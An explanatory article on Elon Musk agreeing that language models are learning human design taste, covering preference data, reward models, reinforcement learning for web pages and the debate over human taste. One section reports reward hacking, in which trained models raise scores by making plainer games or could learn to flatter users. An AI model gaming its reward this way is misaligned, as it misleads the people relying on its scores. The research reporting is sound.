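# Elon Musk's agreement that AI is learning human taste in design

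## What Taylor wrote and what Musk agreed to

In October 2026, Benji Taylor, the head of design at the social network X and its parent company SpaceXAI, wrote on X that language models are getting good at picking up human taste. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns both, replied "True".

A language model is an AI system that learns to continue a piece of text from a very large amount of writing. It can also produce web pages and app screens, because these are made from code, which is text. Taste is the ability to tell better from worse in how something looks, sounds or feels to use, and to choose accordingly. A designer who sketches ten logos uses taste to decide which one to keep. Computers have helped designers sketch for decades, but Taylor's claim is about choosing between the designs.

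The two posts are short and provide little context. Musk spoke at greater length about AI and taste at a public event on 10 October, and both men's jobs are also relevant to interpreting the posts.

### Taylor, Musk and their companies

Taylor made his name with Family, a wallet app in which people hold their own cryptocurrency, built by Los Feliz Engineering, a company he founded. Aave, a cryptocurrency lending business, bought the company, and Taylor became Aave's chief product officer. He then led design for Base, a blockchain network that belongs to the exchange Coinbase, before Musk hired him to lead design at X, as The Block reported in *Elon Musk taps former Base, Aave exec Benji Taylor to lead design on X* (2026). According to a promotional profile, YesPress' *Benji Taylor* (2026), the sale took place in September 2023, Taylor announced the X job on 25 March 2026, and his role covers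 X, xAI and SpaceX.

The profile is gushing, but it has some useful detail on what Taylor cares about in design. In Family, the label on a button changed from "Continue" to "Confirm" letter by letter. Taylor compared a neglected corner of an app to a dirty bathroom in a fancy restaurant. If this is the sort of thing Taylor means by taste, the claim about models is fairly ambitious, because learning when a moving letter delights people and when it irritates them would be much harder than learning that they prefer an uncluttered page.

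YesPress reports that Taylor, as a teenager in London, kept a folder of thousands of saved images, animations and interface designs and looked through it every day. A model would have to learn taste in a roughly similar way, from many examples and some record of which ones people liked.

In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June. In July xAI became SpaceXAI, which also owns X, as Pearl (2026) explained in *xAI Is Dead. Long Live SpaceXAI*. In early October Musk said the unit would be renamed SpaceXSI. Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that President Trump had called for people to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Constantin (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* that Musk had set no date for the change.

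Taylor is head of design at a company where Musk is chief executive, so Musk's "True" was public agreement with an employee about the kind of product their company sells.

Musk has a large financial stake in that product. In March he said that Grok needed rebuilding from the foundations up. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a tool that writes software with AI. At a staff meeting that month, Musk told Cursor's employees that xAI had "fallen behind", according to a report by The Information that Pearl cited in *Not 'Used to Losing'* (2026). A coding tool that produces attractive screens is worth more than one whose output a designer has to redo, so Musk gains if customers believe that models have taste. He gains even if they buy a competitor's model. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from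 SpaceX, as IBTimes UK reported in *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

Taylor's interest is more mixed. He leads design at a company that sells a language model, makes design tools, and has been recruiting designers. But when he says that machines are acquiring taste, he is also saying that his own skill is becoming less scarce. That's a reason to give his word a little more weight than Musk's on this point, though neither man is an independent observer.

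Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes live technology shows on X that attract modest but valuable audiences of AI insiders, though AI enthusiasts remain a tiny subset of the site's users. A claim about models posted there is likely to reach people who build them, invest in them or might later work on them well before it reaches the general public.

### Musk's remarks at the X Takeover

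On Saturday 10 October, Musk gave an interview at an event called X Takeover. Business Insider reported on it the following Wednesday, and other outlets worked from that report. Musk was defending AI music against the label "slop-core", which combines "slop", a dismissive word for plentiful, generic and careless AI output, with "-core", an ending that fans attach to the names of styles. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk admits he might be suffering from AI-delusions* (2026) quotes his reply, "Frankly it's awesome-core." He also called AI music "really good" and said it surprised him: "Wow, AI can do good taste? That's pretty wild."

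He was just as enthusiastic about AI music videos, IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk Says 'AI Music Is Really Good'* (2026). The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) loosely paraphrases Musk in *马斯克：AI开始懂得什么是美了，这比会写代码更惊人* (roughly, "AI is starting to understand beauty, and this is more astonishing than writing code"). In that account, Musk used to think AI was good only for logic and software, which follow regular rules. He now ranks an AI-made music video among the 20 best he has ever seen, and says AI understands harmony and can stir emotions.

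This is thin evidence about taste. Somebody presumably typed the instructions for that video, looked at the results, threw out the failures and posted the best attempt, and other people then shared it until it reached Musk. Human taste was involved at each step. The video's place in his top 20 shows that AI tools can help make something he loves, but it shows little about what a model would produce if nobody sorted the results. Blind listening tests are a better guide to the music than any one listener's list.

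The remark that made headlines seemed to be about mental health. "I've had AI or SI psychosis probably like half a dozen times," Musk said of the past year, using "SI" for Trump's super intelligence. He added that he had "a little bit of cyber psychosis", then said, "Maybe a lot actually." AI psychosis is an informal name for delusions that grow worse as a person keeps talking to a chatbot, and it has no agreed medical definition. The A.V. Club read Musk's words as close to a confession of illness and treated his praise of AI music as an abrupt change of subject.

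The Chinese portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *马斯克自曝：过去一年里，我大概经历了六次“赛博精神病”* (2026), explained that by psychosis Musk meant his own belief that AI can understand beauty. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says He Has Had 'Cyber Psychosis' Half a Dozen Times* (2026) makes the same link. This reading is probably right. 凤凰网 also recounts how people in technology took up the phrase as a badge of honour during 2026. Guests at a party in May chanted it, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, joked in March that he had cyber psychosis and that a third of the chief executives he knew had it too. Among these people, "psychosis" is a half-joking word for being overwhelmed by what AI can do, and in Musk's case by its taste.

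The reports word Musk's claim slightly differently. In the English quotation, AI can "do" good taste, which is about its output. In the Chinese report and the IBTimes UK summary, AI can "understand" beauty, which is about what goes on inside the system. Musk may have said both during the interview, but a song that pleases him is direct evidence only for the claim about output.

May (2026), in *Elon Musk's attempts to rebrand AI slop are hilarious*, written for the design magazine Creative Bloq, argued that no amount of renaming would fix AI's growing reputation problem. That reputation matters here because models are supposed to be learning the public's taste, and part of the public calls their output slop. Later in October, viewers ridiculed Musk's AI-generated clip of *The Odyssey*, as Euronews reported in *'Pure garbage'* (2026). One called it an "utter waste of time and money like most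 of Musk Inc." The reference to Musk's businesses shows a problem with using such reactions as a measure, since people who dislike Musk, or AI on principle, had a reason to hate the clip before watching it.

A larger gap is that Taylor wrote about language models, while Musk's examples in the interview were songs and videos, which generally come from systems that learn from sound and moving images. Success in one medium doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Unlike someone listening to a song, someone using an interface has to get through a sign-up page, find the right button and understand an error message, so a good part of taste in interface design is a feel for where people will get stuck. Musk's delight in AI music may explain why he agreed with Taylor, but it isn't evidence that Taylor is right about interface design.

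### How much one word can carry

Musk had given the same kind of answer in April 2026, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted on X that people come in three states. In 凤凰网's Chinese translation, these are AI euphoria, AI psychosis, and psychosis about AI psychosis. The Chinese report gives Musk's one-word reply as 对, which could stand for "true", "right" or "yes".

It's hard to say what Musk was agreeing to in his April reply. He may have thought the three states seriously described the people around him, or he may have found the joke funny. He gave no hint in the reply of which state he was in, but six months later he more or less said so when he admitted to half a dozen bouts of the psychosis.

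Musk's "True" to Taylor has the same limits. It shows that he saw the post and was willing to agree publicly with its gist. It doesn't show how confident he is, which models he had in mind or whether he had tried any of them on a design task. His X Takeover remarks make it unlikely that he was merely being polite to an employee, because in the same month he told an audience, at length and with some excitement, that AI shows taste.

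The attention a Musk post gets is no guide to its content either. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Tweeted a Thing* described what happened after he posted a few stray thoughts about an Apple event. By the site's estimate, the post took Musk three seconds, and dozens of journalists then spent many hours writing near-identical articles about what it meant, largely to rank in search results. A one-word reply leaves even more room for interpretation, because readers have to work out the claim themselves.

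### Predicting, making and deciding

Taylor wrote that AI is learning human taste in design, which is far from the claim readers are most likely to infer, that AI now makes design decisions. Suppose X needs a sign-up page for a payments service (it was building one, X Money, when it hired Taylor) and has two drafts. One has a field for an email address and a single large button. The other has fields for a name, a home address, a phone number and a date of birth, all on one screen.

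Someone could ask a language model to predict which of the two drafts most people will prefer, and then ask people which they prefer. Over a hundred such pairs, a coin toss would match the majority about fifty times. A model that matched it eighty times would have learned something about human taste without drawing anything.

Making a design is a separate test, in which the model writes the code for a sign-up page from scratch and people compare the result with a professional designer's page without knowing which is which. This can be harder than predicting, because the model has to find a good page among countless possible ones, and a single ugly element can spoil it. But it can also be easier, because a model could do respectably well by reproducing a layout that thousands of websites already use, even if it couldn't tell which of two unfamiliar pages is better.

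Somebody then has to decide what X builds, including whether the page asks for a date of birth, how much fraud the company will accept in exchange for a shorter form, and which draft goes live on Monday. People's preferences are only one consideration. The company's lawyers may insist on the long form even if nearly everyone prefers the short one. Deciding is also more a matter of authority than of skill, since a company could give a model the choice or withhold it regardless of how well the model predicts.

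Taylor's claim is about predicting taste, since picking up someone's taste means learning what they like. Taylor may well have had making in mind too, because designers mostly encounter these models through the pages the models produce. Musk's line about AI that can "do" good taste is plainly about making, though in music. But the claim he called true was that models are getting good at learning what people like, which means that they are improving but doesn't specify how good they are now.

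The claim "AI now makes design decisions" goes further than this in two ways. It implies that the model chooses in place of a person, whereas Taylor credited the model only with a sense of what people would choose. It also implies that this change has already happened. Votes on pairs of sign-up pages couldn't establish either point, however well the model did. That would require finding out who approves the pages at actual companies.

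## The case that a model can learn taste from human choices

People who believe a model can learn taste tend to start from the fact that designers spend much of the day making choices. A designer who rejects a typeface may be unable to explain why, but someone can still record the rejection. With enough of these records, they argue, a model can find patterns in the choices, including patterns that no designer has ever put into words. The argument assumes only that taste shows up in choices and that people can record those choices and train a model on them, so it doesn't require a theory of beauty.

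Learning from human choices has already worked for chatbots. People compared pairs of answers, and AI companies trained their models to give more answers like the ones people preferred. In *Kill the Slop*, Catanzaro (2026) credits this technique with making products like ChatGPT ready for wide use.

Design is harder to measure than most of what chatbots do, and Castello Branco (2026) argued in *Ending AI Slop* that measurement is the main obstacle because "capability follows measurability". In her view, models became good at writing software because a computer can run a program and check the result. If so, anyone who finds a way to measure design should be able to make models better at it too.

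### The companies making the case

Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic called it "more tasteful and creative when completing professional tasks" and said it produced better interfaces, slides and documents. A spokesperson told Axios for *AI's taste test* that "tasteful" meant output closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work". This definition is useful because anyone could test it by showing practitioners unlabelled work from the old and new models and counting which they prefer. Anthropic did not publish such a count with the claim.

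Claude Design followed a day later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Design to speed up graphic design projects* (2026). A user describes a prototype, slide deck or marketing page, and Claude builds a first version. The user then refines it through conversation, comments on particular elements, direct edits, or sliders for things like spacing and colour. Anthropic says Claude can also read a company's code and design files and apply the company's colours and typefaces to every new project. Following a house style is less of an achievement than having taste, because the company's designers have already made most of the difficult choices. Without such guidance, Claude Design produces work with a recognisable look, which is now spreading across the web.

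Taste Labs, the start-up Castello Branco founded, makes the argument most boldly. Its website promises "making the unverifiable verifiable, starting with design", as quoted by benn in *Can AI make an iPhone?*. The company launched in June 2026 with $18.5 million from investors and, according to AI Engineer's *Taste Labs*, a team of 20. It sells AI companies records of experts' choices, along with the experts' reasons and written grading criteria. It finds its experts by vetting a small group for aesthetic judgement and letting them nominate others.

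Surge, an older data company, also supplies human feedback to the leading AI labs. Its chief executive, Edwin Chen, thinks a model has to learn from people what to care about. He told Fast Company Middle East for *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* that many people in the industry mistakenly expect a model to reason its way to tasteful work if it is smart enough and has trained on enough grading criteria and benchmarks. Still, he said, "It is inevitable that we will get models with taste very soon."

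All of these companies sell what they describe. Chen's view that intelligence and grading criteria aren't enough is convenient for a business that sells human feedback, though it may still be right. Catanzaro's firm, Amplify Partners, co-led the investment in Taste Labs.

The companies are also more specific than Benji Taylor about whose taste they mean. Taylor wrote of "human taste", while Anthropic's spokesperson spoke of experienced practitioners and Taste Labs wants tastemakers. Catanzaro says that when several teams, at companies like the video generator Runway and the design-software maker Figma, trained models on large numbers of votes from ordinary users, the models got better at matching those votes but worse in the judgment of experts. Catanzaro's account is second-hand, and he is an investor with a stake in the conclusion. If it's true, a model can get better at matching the public's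 taste while getting worse at matching designers' taste, so anyone testing Taylor's claim has to choose which of the two to measure.

### How choices become a score

Training starts with two designs for the same request, such as the two sign-up pages from the earlier example. Here the short page is A and the long form is B. A person compares them and picks one. The pick is stored with both pages as one item of preference data, the term for records of people choosing the better of two or more outputs. At Surge, experts see two outputs side by side, rate and comment on them, then move on to the next pair.

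The company then uses these records to train a reward model, which takes in a design and gives it a score that stands in for human approval. Nobody tells the reward model what score a page deserves, because people only said which page they preferred. The trainers therefore need a way to turn two scores into a prediction about a choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

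$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two pages. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. As r_A rises further above r_B, the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 1.5 and 0.7 give the same prediction as 101.5 and 100.7.

Suppose the reward model gives A 1.5 and B 0.7. From the gap of 0.8, the formula gives a 69% chance that a person prefers A. The person chooses A. The training software then calculates a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. The lower the probability, the larger the loss. For 69% the loss is 0.37. The software adjusts the reward model slightly to lower the loss. If the gap widens to 1.2, the probability rises to 77% and the loss falls to 0.26. Had the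 person chosen B, the loss at the original gap would have been 1.17, and the software would have pushed the scores in the opposite direction more than twice as strongly.

Disagreement among people limits how large the gap grows. If 69 out of 100 people choose A over B, a gap of 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.62, while a gap of 1.2 gives 0.64. The larger gap raises the loss on the 31 votes for B by more than it lowers the loss on the 69 votes for A, so training tends to settle near the gap that matches the vote.

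The gap between two pages' scores reflects how lopsided the vote was, but not how strongly anyone felt. Against the same rival, a page that 90% of people find very slightly nicer earns a much higher score than a page that 60% love and the rest hate. A company that wants daring design would have to choose its voters carefully or collect more detailed information than votes.

Once the reward model has learned from enough pairs, it can score a page that nobody has voted on. The claim that AI is learning taste is partly a claim that it can predict human choices, and the trainers can check this on pairs they held back from training.

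Researchers scored pictures for their looks long before they scored web pages. In 2017, Google's NIMA model predicted the ratings people would give photographs. In 2023, ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic collected people's choices between AI-generated images and trained scoring models on them.

### How a score becomes a better page

The code for a web page has no appearance until a browser draws it, so the training software opens the page in a browser and sends a screenshot to a scorer. The scorer can be a reward model trained on people's choices, or a general vision model (an AI system that answers questions about pictures) with written instructions on what to look for.

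The next stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of what scores well. In the version most of these projects use, the language model writes a group of pages for one request, and software scores each page and compares it with the group's average. The software then makes the code in the above-average pages a little more likely and the code in the below-average pages a little less likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct page. Over hundreds of rounds, its pages drift towards whatever the scorer rates highly.

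In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied this to whole websites. They first trained a small language model from Alibaba, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 600 sites written by GPT-4.1. They then ran 400 rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model made 16 attempts at each request. A site that failed to build scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored screenshots of the others from 0 to 5 on criteria such as layout, colour, typography and fit with the request. The model earned small bonuses for producing a site that ran without errors and for planning its work in the required format.

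On 101 test requests, the share of sites that displayed without errors rose from 31% to 96%. The average mark for looks rose from 2.73 to 3.94, slightly above every other model in the comparison, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025. But the new model's sites passed only 29% of the tests of buttons, forms and other functions, up from under 2%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's passed 58%.

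GPT-4o did the scoring both during training and in the final test, so some of the improvement in looks could come from the model adapting to quirks in GPT-4o's scoring. To check the scores, Jiang and colleagues had three experienced front-end developers rate the 101 sites for function and looks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the automatic scores. That's fairly strong, but the sites varied widely in quality, and it's easier to tell a broken page from a decent one than to rank two decent ones, which requires taste.

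*Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, similar method from Microsoft Research Asia that gave each page three scores. The first measured whether the code was valid. GPT-5 gave the second after looking at a screenshot of the full page. An AI agent gave the third by planning a series of clicks and other actions, trying them, and awarding a point for each one that worked. A model trained this way, with only 4 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a test of 840 page requests, although the team had built the test itself and scored it with the same kind of agents.

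Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to assess, among other things, how well a page used modern design features "such as lighting, transparency, and gradients". An experienced designer quoted by Fast Company Middle East still recognises AI-made websites partly by their gradients, in which one colour fades into another. If a scorer gives points for gradients, a model trained on its scores will learn to use them, so what looks like the model's own taste may just come from the scorer's instructions.

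Neither team collected new human choices to train its scorer. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had learned something about what people like during their own training, and the smaller models learned from them. These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn to make pages that a scorer rates highly, but only indirect evidence that it can learn taste from human choices.

### Breaking taste into questions

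A single overall mark is a crude way to judge a page. A person or a model can instead grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Castello Branco's example is the brand of a software company called Reducto. It's hard to say whether a new page is "great" or even "on brand", but an expert can split the brand into colours, typography, motion and textures, and a program or a model can check each one. Castello Branco would grade a new page on these components instead of its resemblance to Reducto's existing site, so that a new combination of them can still score well.

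In *AesCode*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of breakdown helps. Their models wrote code for slides, posters and dashboards. For each request, an image generator first drew a picture of how the result might look. Software turned the request and the picture into a structured list of elements and their relations, such as which text belongs in which panel, and then into yes-or-no questions. A vision model answered the questions about the finished page, and the share of yes answers became part of the training score. Fixed programs checked other properties, including whether the required text was present and whether anything ran off the edge.

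The team then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with different versions of the visual score. In the final test, its designs scored 75.8 out of 100 for visual quality after training with the yes-or-no questions, 68.9 with a single overall mark from a vision model, and 68.1 with only the fixed programs and no visual judgement. The overall mark therefore added less than a point. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the mark being sparse and unstable. A low overall mark also doesn't show what is wrong with the page, while a "no" to a question about overlapping text does.

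Answers to the questions matched human opinion reasonably well. In a blind study, the majority answer from human reviewers matched the vision model's on 89.3% of a sample of the training questions. When people chose between two designs, the one they preferred also scored higher on the separate checklist used in the final test 81% of the time. In the sign-up page example, a model that reached about that level would have learned something about taste.

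The same results also show the limits of rubrics. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 88 for layout but only 53 for style, which covered typography, colour and finish. No model in the comparison, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, reached 60 for style. The standard was strict, since a design got credit only if it needed no more visual work before delivery. Still, the pattern fits Chen's complaint, because a checklist is good at catching a heading that collides with a chart but much less help in choosing a typeface that gives a poster character.

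Rubrics also hide many human choices. Nick Heiner, who runs the part of Surge that builds training environments, listed some of them for Fast Company Middle East. Somebody selects the experts, writes their instructions, decides whose opinions count for more and demotes reviewers who do poor work. Heiner concluded that a model picks up the taste of the people who manage the data as well as the taste of the experts. In Gao and colleagues' work, an image generator was a further influence, because it made the pictures that guided the questions.

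### Sketches, comments and edits

Clicking on the better of two screens takes a few seconds and discards nearly everything the designer knows about them. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, a study from Apple, compared this with the kinds of feedback designers give one another at work. They recruited 21 designers at their company, with between 2 and more than 30 years of experience, and showed them screens that a language model had made. Each designer spent about ten minutes on each of four tasks:

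- picking the better of two screens
- typing comments about a screen
- sketching, which meant drawing boxes or points on a screen and attaching a note to each
- editing the screen directly in design software

The designers produced 1,460 annotations. Ranking was by far the quickest task, at nearly five a minute, and yielded 1,063 of them. The rest were 181 sketched screens, 152 commented screens and only 64 edited ones, because an edit took almost three and a half minutes on average.

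Wu and colleagues then turned the designers' feedback into pairs of screens, treating one screen in each pair as better. An edited screen was treated as better than its original. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page to follow the designer's notes, and the researchers treated the new version as better. This assumes that the rewrite was an improvement, which must sometimes have been false, especially when the designer's comment was a vague one about "information hierarchy".

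To check the pairs, six members of the research team judged samples without knowing which screen was supposed to be better. They agreed with the designers on 49.2% of the ranked pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 57.3% for comments, 63.6% for sketches and 76.1% for direct edits. Some of the disagreement over rankings is surely real disagreement about design, but the comparison with edits isn't quite fair. A designer had deliberately improved one screen in each edited pair, which should make the better one easier to spot, while the ranked pairs came from screens that software had already filtered to remove obviously bad ones.

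The more important test was whether the feedback made models better at design. For each kind of feedback, the team trained a reward model that took a screenshot and a description and produced a score. The training rule was simpler than Bradley–Terry and penalised the reward model unless the preferred screen scored higher by a set margin. A language model then produced a large batch of pages, the reward model scored them, and the team trained the language model to favour the top-scoring page for each description over a random one. The language model learned from this fixed batch and didn't keep making new attempts, as it would in the reinforcement learning described above.

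In blind comparisons, training on sketches produced the best model, and training on direct edits produced the next best. Training on comments or rankings brought no improvement or made the model slightly worse, and rankings gave the worst results even though they were the largest dataset. The team then used the sketch-trained reward model to improve a stronger language model, Qwen3-Coder. The judges preferred the improved version's screens to those of GPT-5, OpenAI's much larger model at the time.

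This is a remarkable result from 181 annotated screens, though they weren't the only training data. The reward model started from UIClip, an existing model for scoring interfaces, and was trained on both the designers' pairs and others that UIClip had labelled. The judges were the same six researchers, and they saw only the first screen of each design, so they couldn't tell whether anything worked. But the experiment covers every step of the argument. Designers gave feedback, a reward model learned from it, a language model learned from the reward model, and people who didn't know which model had made which screen preferred the result. Of the experiments described here, it most directly supports the view that models can learn taste from people.

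The result also poses a problem for the simplest form of that view. If taste shows in choices, a thousand choices should teach a model more than 181 marked-up screens, but they didn't. The designers passed on more of what they knew by pointing at a flaw and saying how to fix it. Claude Design also lets users comment and edit directly, although Anthropic's launch post presents these only as ways to finish a design.

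### When the score rises and the design gets worse

A score only approximates human approval, so a model can raise its score without designing anything better. It may find a kind of page that gets higher scores than it deserves, then produce more and more of it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is probably the most serious technical objection to learning taste this way.

Reward hacking can happen even if the scorer is usually right and the model has no intention to cheat. Gao and colleagues' smaller model made 1,024 pages in each of 400 rounds, or about 410,000 in all. If a scorer has a blind spot, some of those pages will land in it by chance. They get above-average scores, so training makes similar pages more common with each round.

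*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a language model trained to build small browser games. An AI agent played each game for up to eight turns, while a vision model rated the screenshots and checked whether each action worked. Training on the resulting score alone raised the games' functionality from 56.1 to 60.5 out of 100 on a separate test, but lowered their score for looks from 81.5 to 71.3. The model had learned to make plainer games with fewer features, because a few simple interactions were easy to verify and the missing visual detail hardly affected the training score.

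A team could easily have missed this. On a test of ordinary web pages, the same model's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 52.2%, which looks like success. (The scores for looks came from software too, so the decline is one AI system's finding about another.)

To remedy this, Wang and colleagues gave the scorer a reference version of each game, which GPT-5.5 had made before training. During training, a vision model compared the new game's best screenshot with the reference's and deducted points if the new one looked clearly worse. The score for looks went back up to 82.3, and functionality ended at 58.2, still above where it had started. When the team used the untrained model's games as references instead, looks recovered just as well at first, but several results slipped later in training.

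This remedy does more to keep a game's looks from getting worse than to improve them. A game that looked better than its reference got no extra credit, and the score for looks rose by less than a point overall. The bigger gain, to 87.5, came when the team also traced which lines of code ran during each successful action and gave those lines more of the credit.

*Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) describes a stricter approach that doesn't use an AI scorer for looks. Five fixed rules check a slide's proportions, white space, overlaps, visual balance and the readability of its text. The rules give the same result every time, and anyone can inspect them. But a slide can pass all five checks and still be dull, so the rules mostly guard against bad design. Catanzaro similarly says that Taste Labs aims first to help models avoid bad work reliably, and later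 to help them produce distinctive work.

Taste Labs has also seen reward hacking in experiments with agents that rebuild web pages to match a brand, according to AI Engineer. Castello Branco's answer is to use programs to check whatever they can and people for the rest. She wants people's comments tied to the exact code they refer to. When two experts disagree about alignment, she treats it as a probable mistake in the data, but she treats disagreement about style as useful information about what different people like.

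Human approval can also be gamed, because people enjoy praise. Taste Labs' website ends with a game in which visitors pick the designs they like, and benn noticed that it congratulates them on their taste whatever they pick. That's harmless as marketing, but a model that trains on users' approval can learn to flatter them too, which would raise its score without improving its designs.

People could in principle score every page during training. At the speed of the Apple designers, one comparison for each of Gao and colleagues' 410,000 pages would take about 1,400 hours. The freelance platform Contra told Fast Company Middle East that leading creative professionals earn roughly $50 to $250 an hour for this kind of work, so the comparisons would cost between $70,000 and $360,000. A large AI company could easily afford that. The main difficulty is the delay, because training would have to stop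 400 times while designers looked at another thousand pages. Having people teach the scorer and check samples of its work is far quicker, but it leaves many pages unchecked, where a blind spot can go unnoticed.

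## The case that taste stays with people

Many people who build AI systems, or work with them every day, think taste will remain a human job. They give two reasons and often switch between them. The practical reason is that models are good at execution and poor at choosing, so people should do the choosing. This is a claim about ability, and a better model could prove it wrong. The principled reason is that taste belongs to someone who lives with what they choose. On that view, a model could match every choice a great designer makes and still have no taste.

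### "Taste is a new core skill"

On 14 February 2026, Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, posted on X that taste would become even more important in the age of AI. "When anyone can make anything, the big differentiator is what you choose to make," he wrote, linking to his 2002 essay on taste. Two days later, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, posted "Taste is a new core skill."

Business Insider's *Is taste a 'new core skill'?* covered the argument that broke out. A Google engineer wrote that AI will make anything, but that deciding whether the result is worth keeping takes human taste. Others posted pictures of the music producer Rick Rubin as the software engineer of 2030. Rubin once told an interviewer that he has no technical ability and that people pay him for his confidence in his own taste. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of the month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief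 executive, was calling taste one of the things the best research teams are built on.

The economic half of this argument is sound. When something becomes cheap to make, knowing what to make is worth more. Celine Nguyen describes a precedent in *Why We Like Things*. In the early 19th century, Britain's factories made more goods than any other country's, but French products dominated the luxury market. In 1835 the politician William Ewart told Parliament that the French had better taste, and the inquiry that followed led to public design schools and to museums such as the V&A.

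But Britain's machines couldn't choose a pattern, so the people who could were bound to gain. Today's argument also depends on people continuing to choose better than models do, and neither Graham nor Brockman gives a reason in his post to believe they will. Nan Yu, head of product at the software company Linear, told his readers that "you probably don't have better taste than AI". Matt Shumer, who wrote a widely shared essay on AI that month, was blunter: "If an AI can train on it, it can learn it."

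The Google engineer's division of labour is also less secure than it sounds. A reward model selects which drafts to keep, and the one in Apple's experiment did this well enough to improve a language model.

These posts use "taste" to mean several different skills. Graham meant knowing which product to build, Altman meant a feel for where research is going, and the engineer meant sorting good drafts from bad. Someone could be far better than any model at seeing that a payments service is worth building but no better at picking its typeface. So evidence about typefaces wouldn't settle whether Graham is right, and even if he is, that shouldn't reassure someone whose job is picking typefaces.

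In *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, Kyle Chayka quotes his New Yorker column, which called the trend "taste-washing". He argues that AI companies talk about taste because few people outside Silicon Valley find their tools appealing and many find them threatening. The word gives the products "a veneer of liberal humanism". The literary scholar Leif Weatherby, whom Celine Nguyen interviewed, also hears anxiety in this talk, because industry leaders are removing the need for their own employees' skills and have to tell those employees what is left for them to do.

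Chayka's charge is a good reason not to take Brockman's word for it, but it can't show that Brockman is wrong, since people with something to sell are sometimes right. It is also hard to square with the rest of the industry's advertising. Two months later, Anthropic was calling its own model "tasteful", so AI companies evidently think both messages sell.

### Average results and higher ceilings

Designers have a more specific version of the practical view. Dylan Field, who runs the design-software company Figma, says that prompts alone give average results. For example, the request "make a sign-up page for a payments service" leaves open the typeface, the spacing, the colours and the tone of the error messages. The model has to fill these gaps, most likely with whatever was most common in its training data. A designer who knows what the page should feel like can make those choices one at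 a time.

Brandon Jacoby led design for X's core product, including X Money, before leaving in 2025, and has since opened a one-person design practice called Kainoa. In Axios' *Former X design lead launches independent studio*, Jacoby says AI can speed up the execution of a design, but people still have to judge which product is worth building and how to give it a memorable character. AI "lowers the floor, certainly, but the ceiling is always getting higher", he says. He expects more people to build things and expertise to be worth more as a result.

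Jacoby's career partly supports his view. He hands project management and scheduling to AI agents so he can spend his time on design. His consulting for clients including Coinbase had brought in more than a million dollars before the studio officially launched. This income is decent evidence of demand for a designer with his record, but not much evidence of demand for other designers, and some companies have shrunk their design teams, according to the same article.

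Sari Azout, whose company Sublime runs a rival to Pinterest, wrote that AI is "powerful but taste-blind". *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era*, from It's Her Factory, critiques the passage containing that line. Field, Jacoby and Azout all sell something to people who want to exercise taste, much as the companies that take the opposite view sell training data or models.

The software company Brief takes the point about averages furthest. Its *On Taste* argues that a critic distilled from everybody's preferences is the mean by construction, and that the mean of all taste is the competent, inoffensive middle that people call slop. This confuses averaging designs with averaging judges. If a thousand people vote on a thousand sign-up pages, the winner will be the top-ranked page rather than the average one, and a model trained towards it will move away from the average. Averaging the judges does have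 a drawback. Votes don't record how strongly anyone feels, so a model trained on them can be much better than average and still be bland.

Field's remark holds up better. It describes what happens when someone gives a model a prompt with very little guidance. But a model with good default choices would do better with the same prompt, and current training methods are meant to improve those defaults.

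### Ambrosino's two reasons

Andrew Ambrosino leads development of the desktop app for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and has worked as an engineer, a designer and a product manager. Lenny's Newsletter's *OpenAI Codex lead on the new shape of product work* introduces him as someone who thinks taste is becoming the most valuable skill in a workplace full of AI. Unlike Brockman, he explains why models lag in design.

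One of his reasons is that design is harder to grade than code. He said that setting up a loop that teaches a model to tell good design from bad is "just a little bit more tedious and onerous" than asking "does the code compile?" *lessons from andrew ambrosino* credits the remark to Business Insider. Castello Branco, the founder of Taste Labs, names the same obstacle.

Grading is "tedious and onerous," but it can be done, and people are already doing it. Taste Labs sells graded judgments, and research teams at Microsoft and Apple built scorers that worked, though imperfectly. To the extent that the practical view rests on grading, it is likely to weaken with each generation of models. Ambrosino himself expects the grading problem to be solved before the other one.

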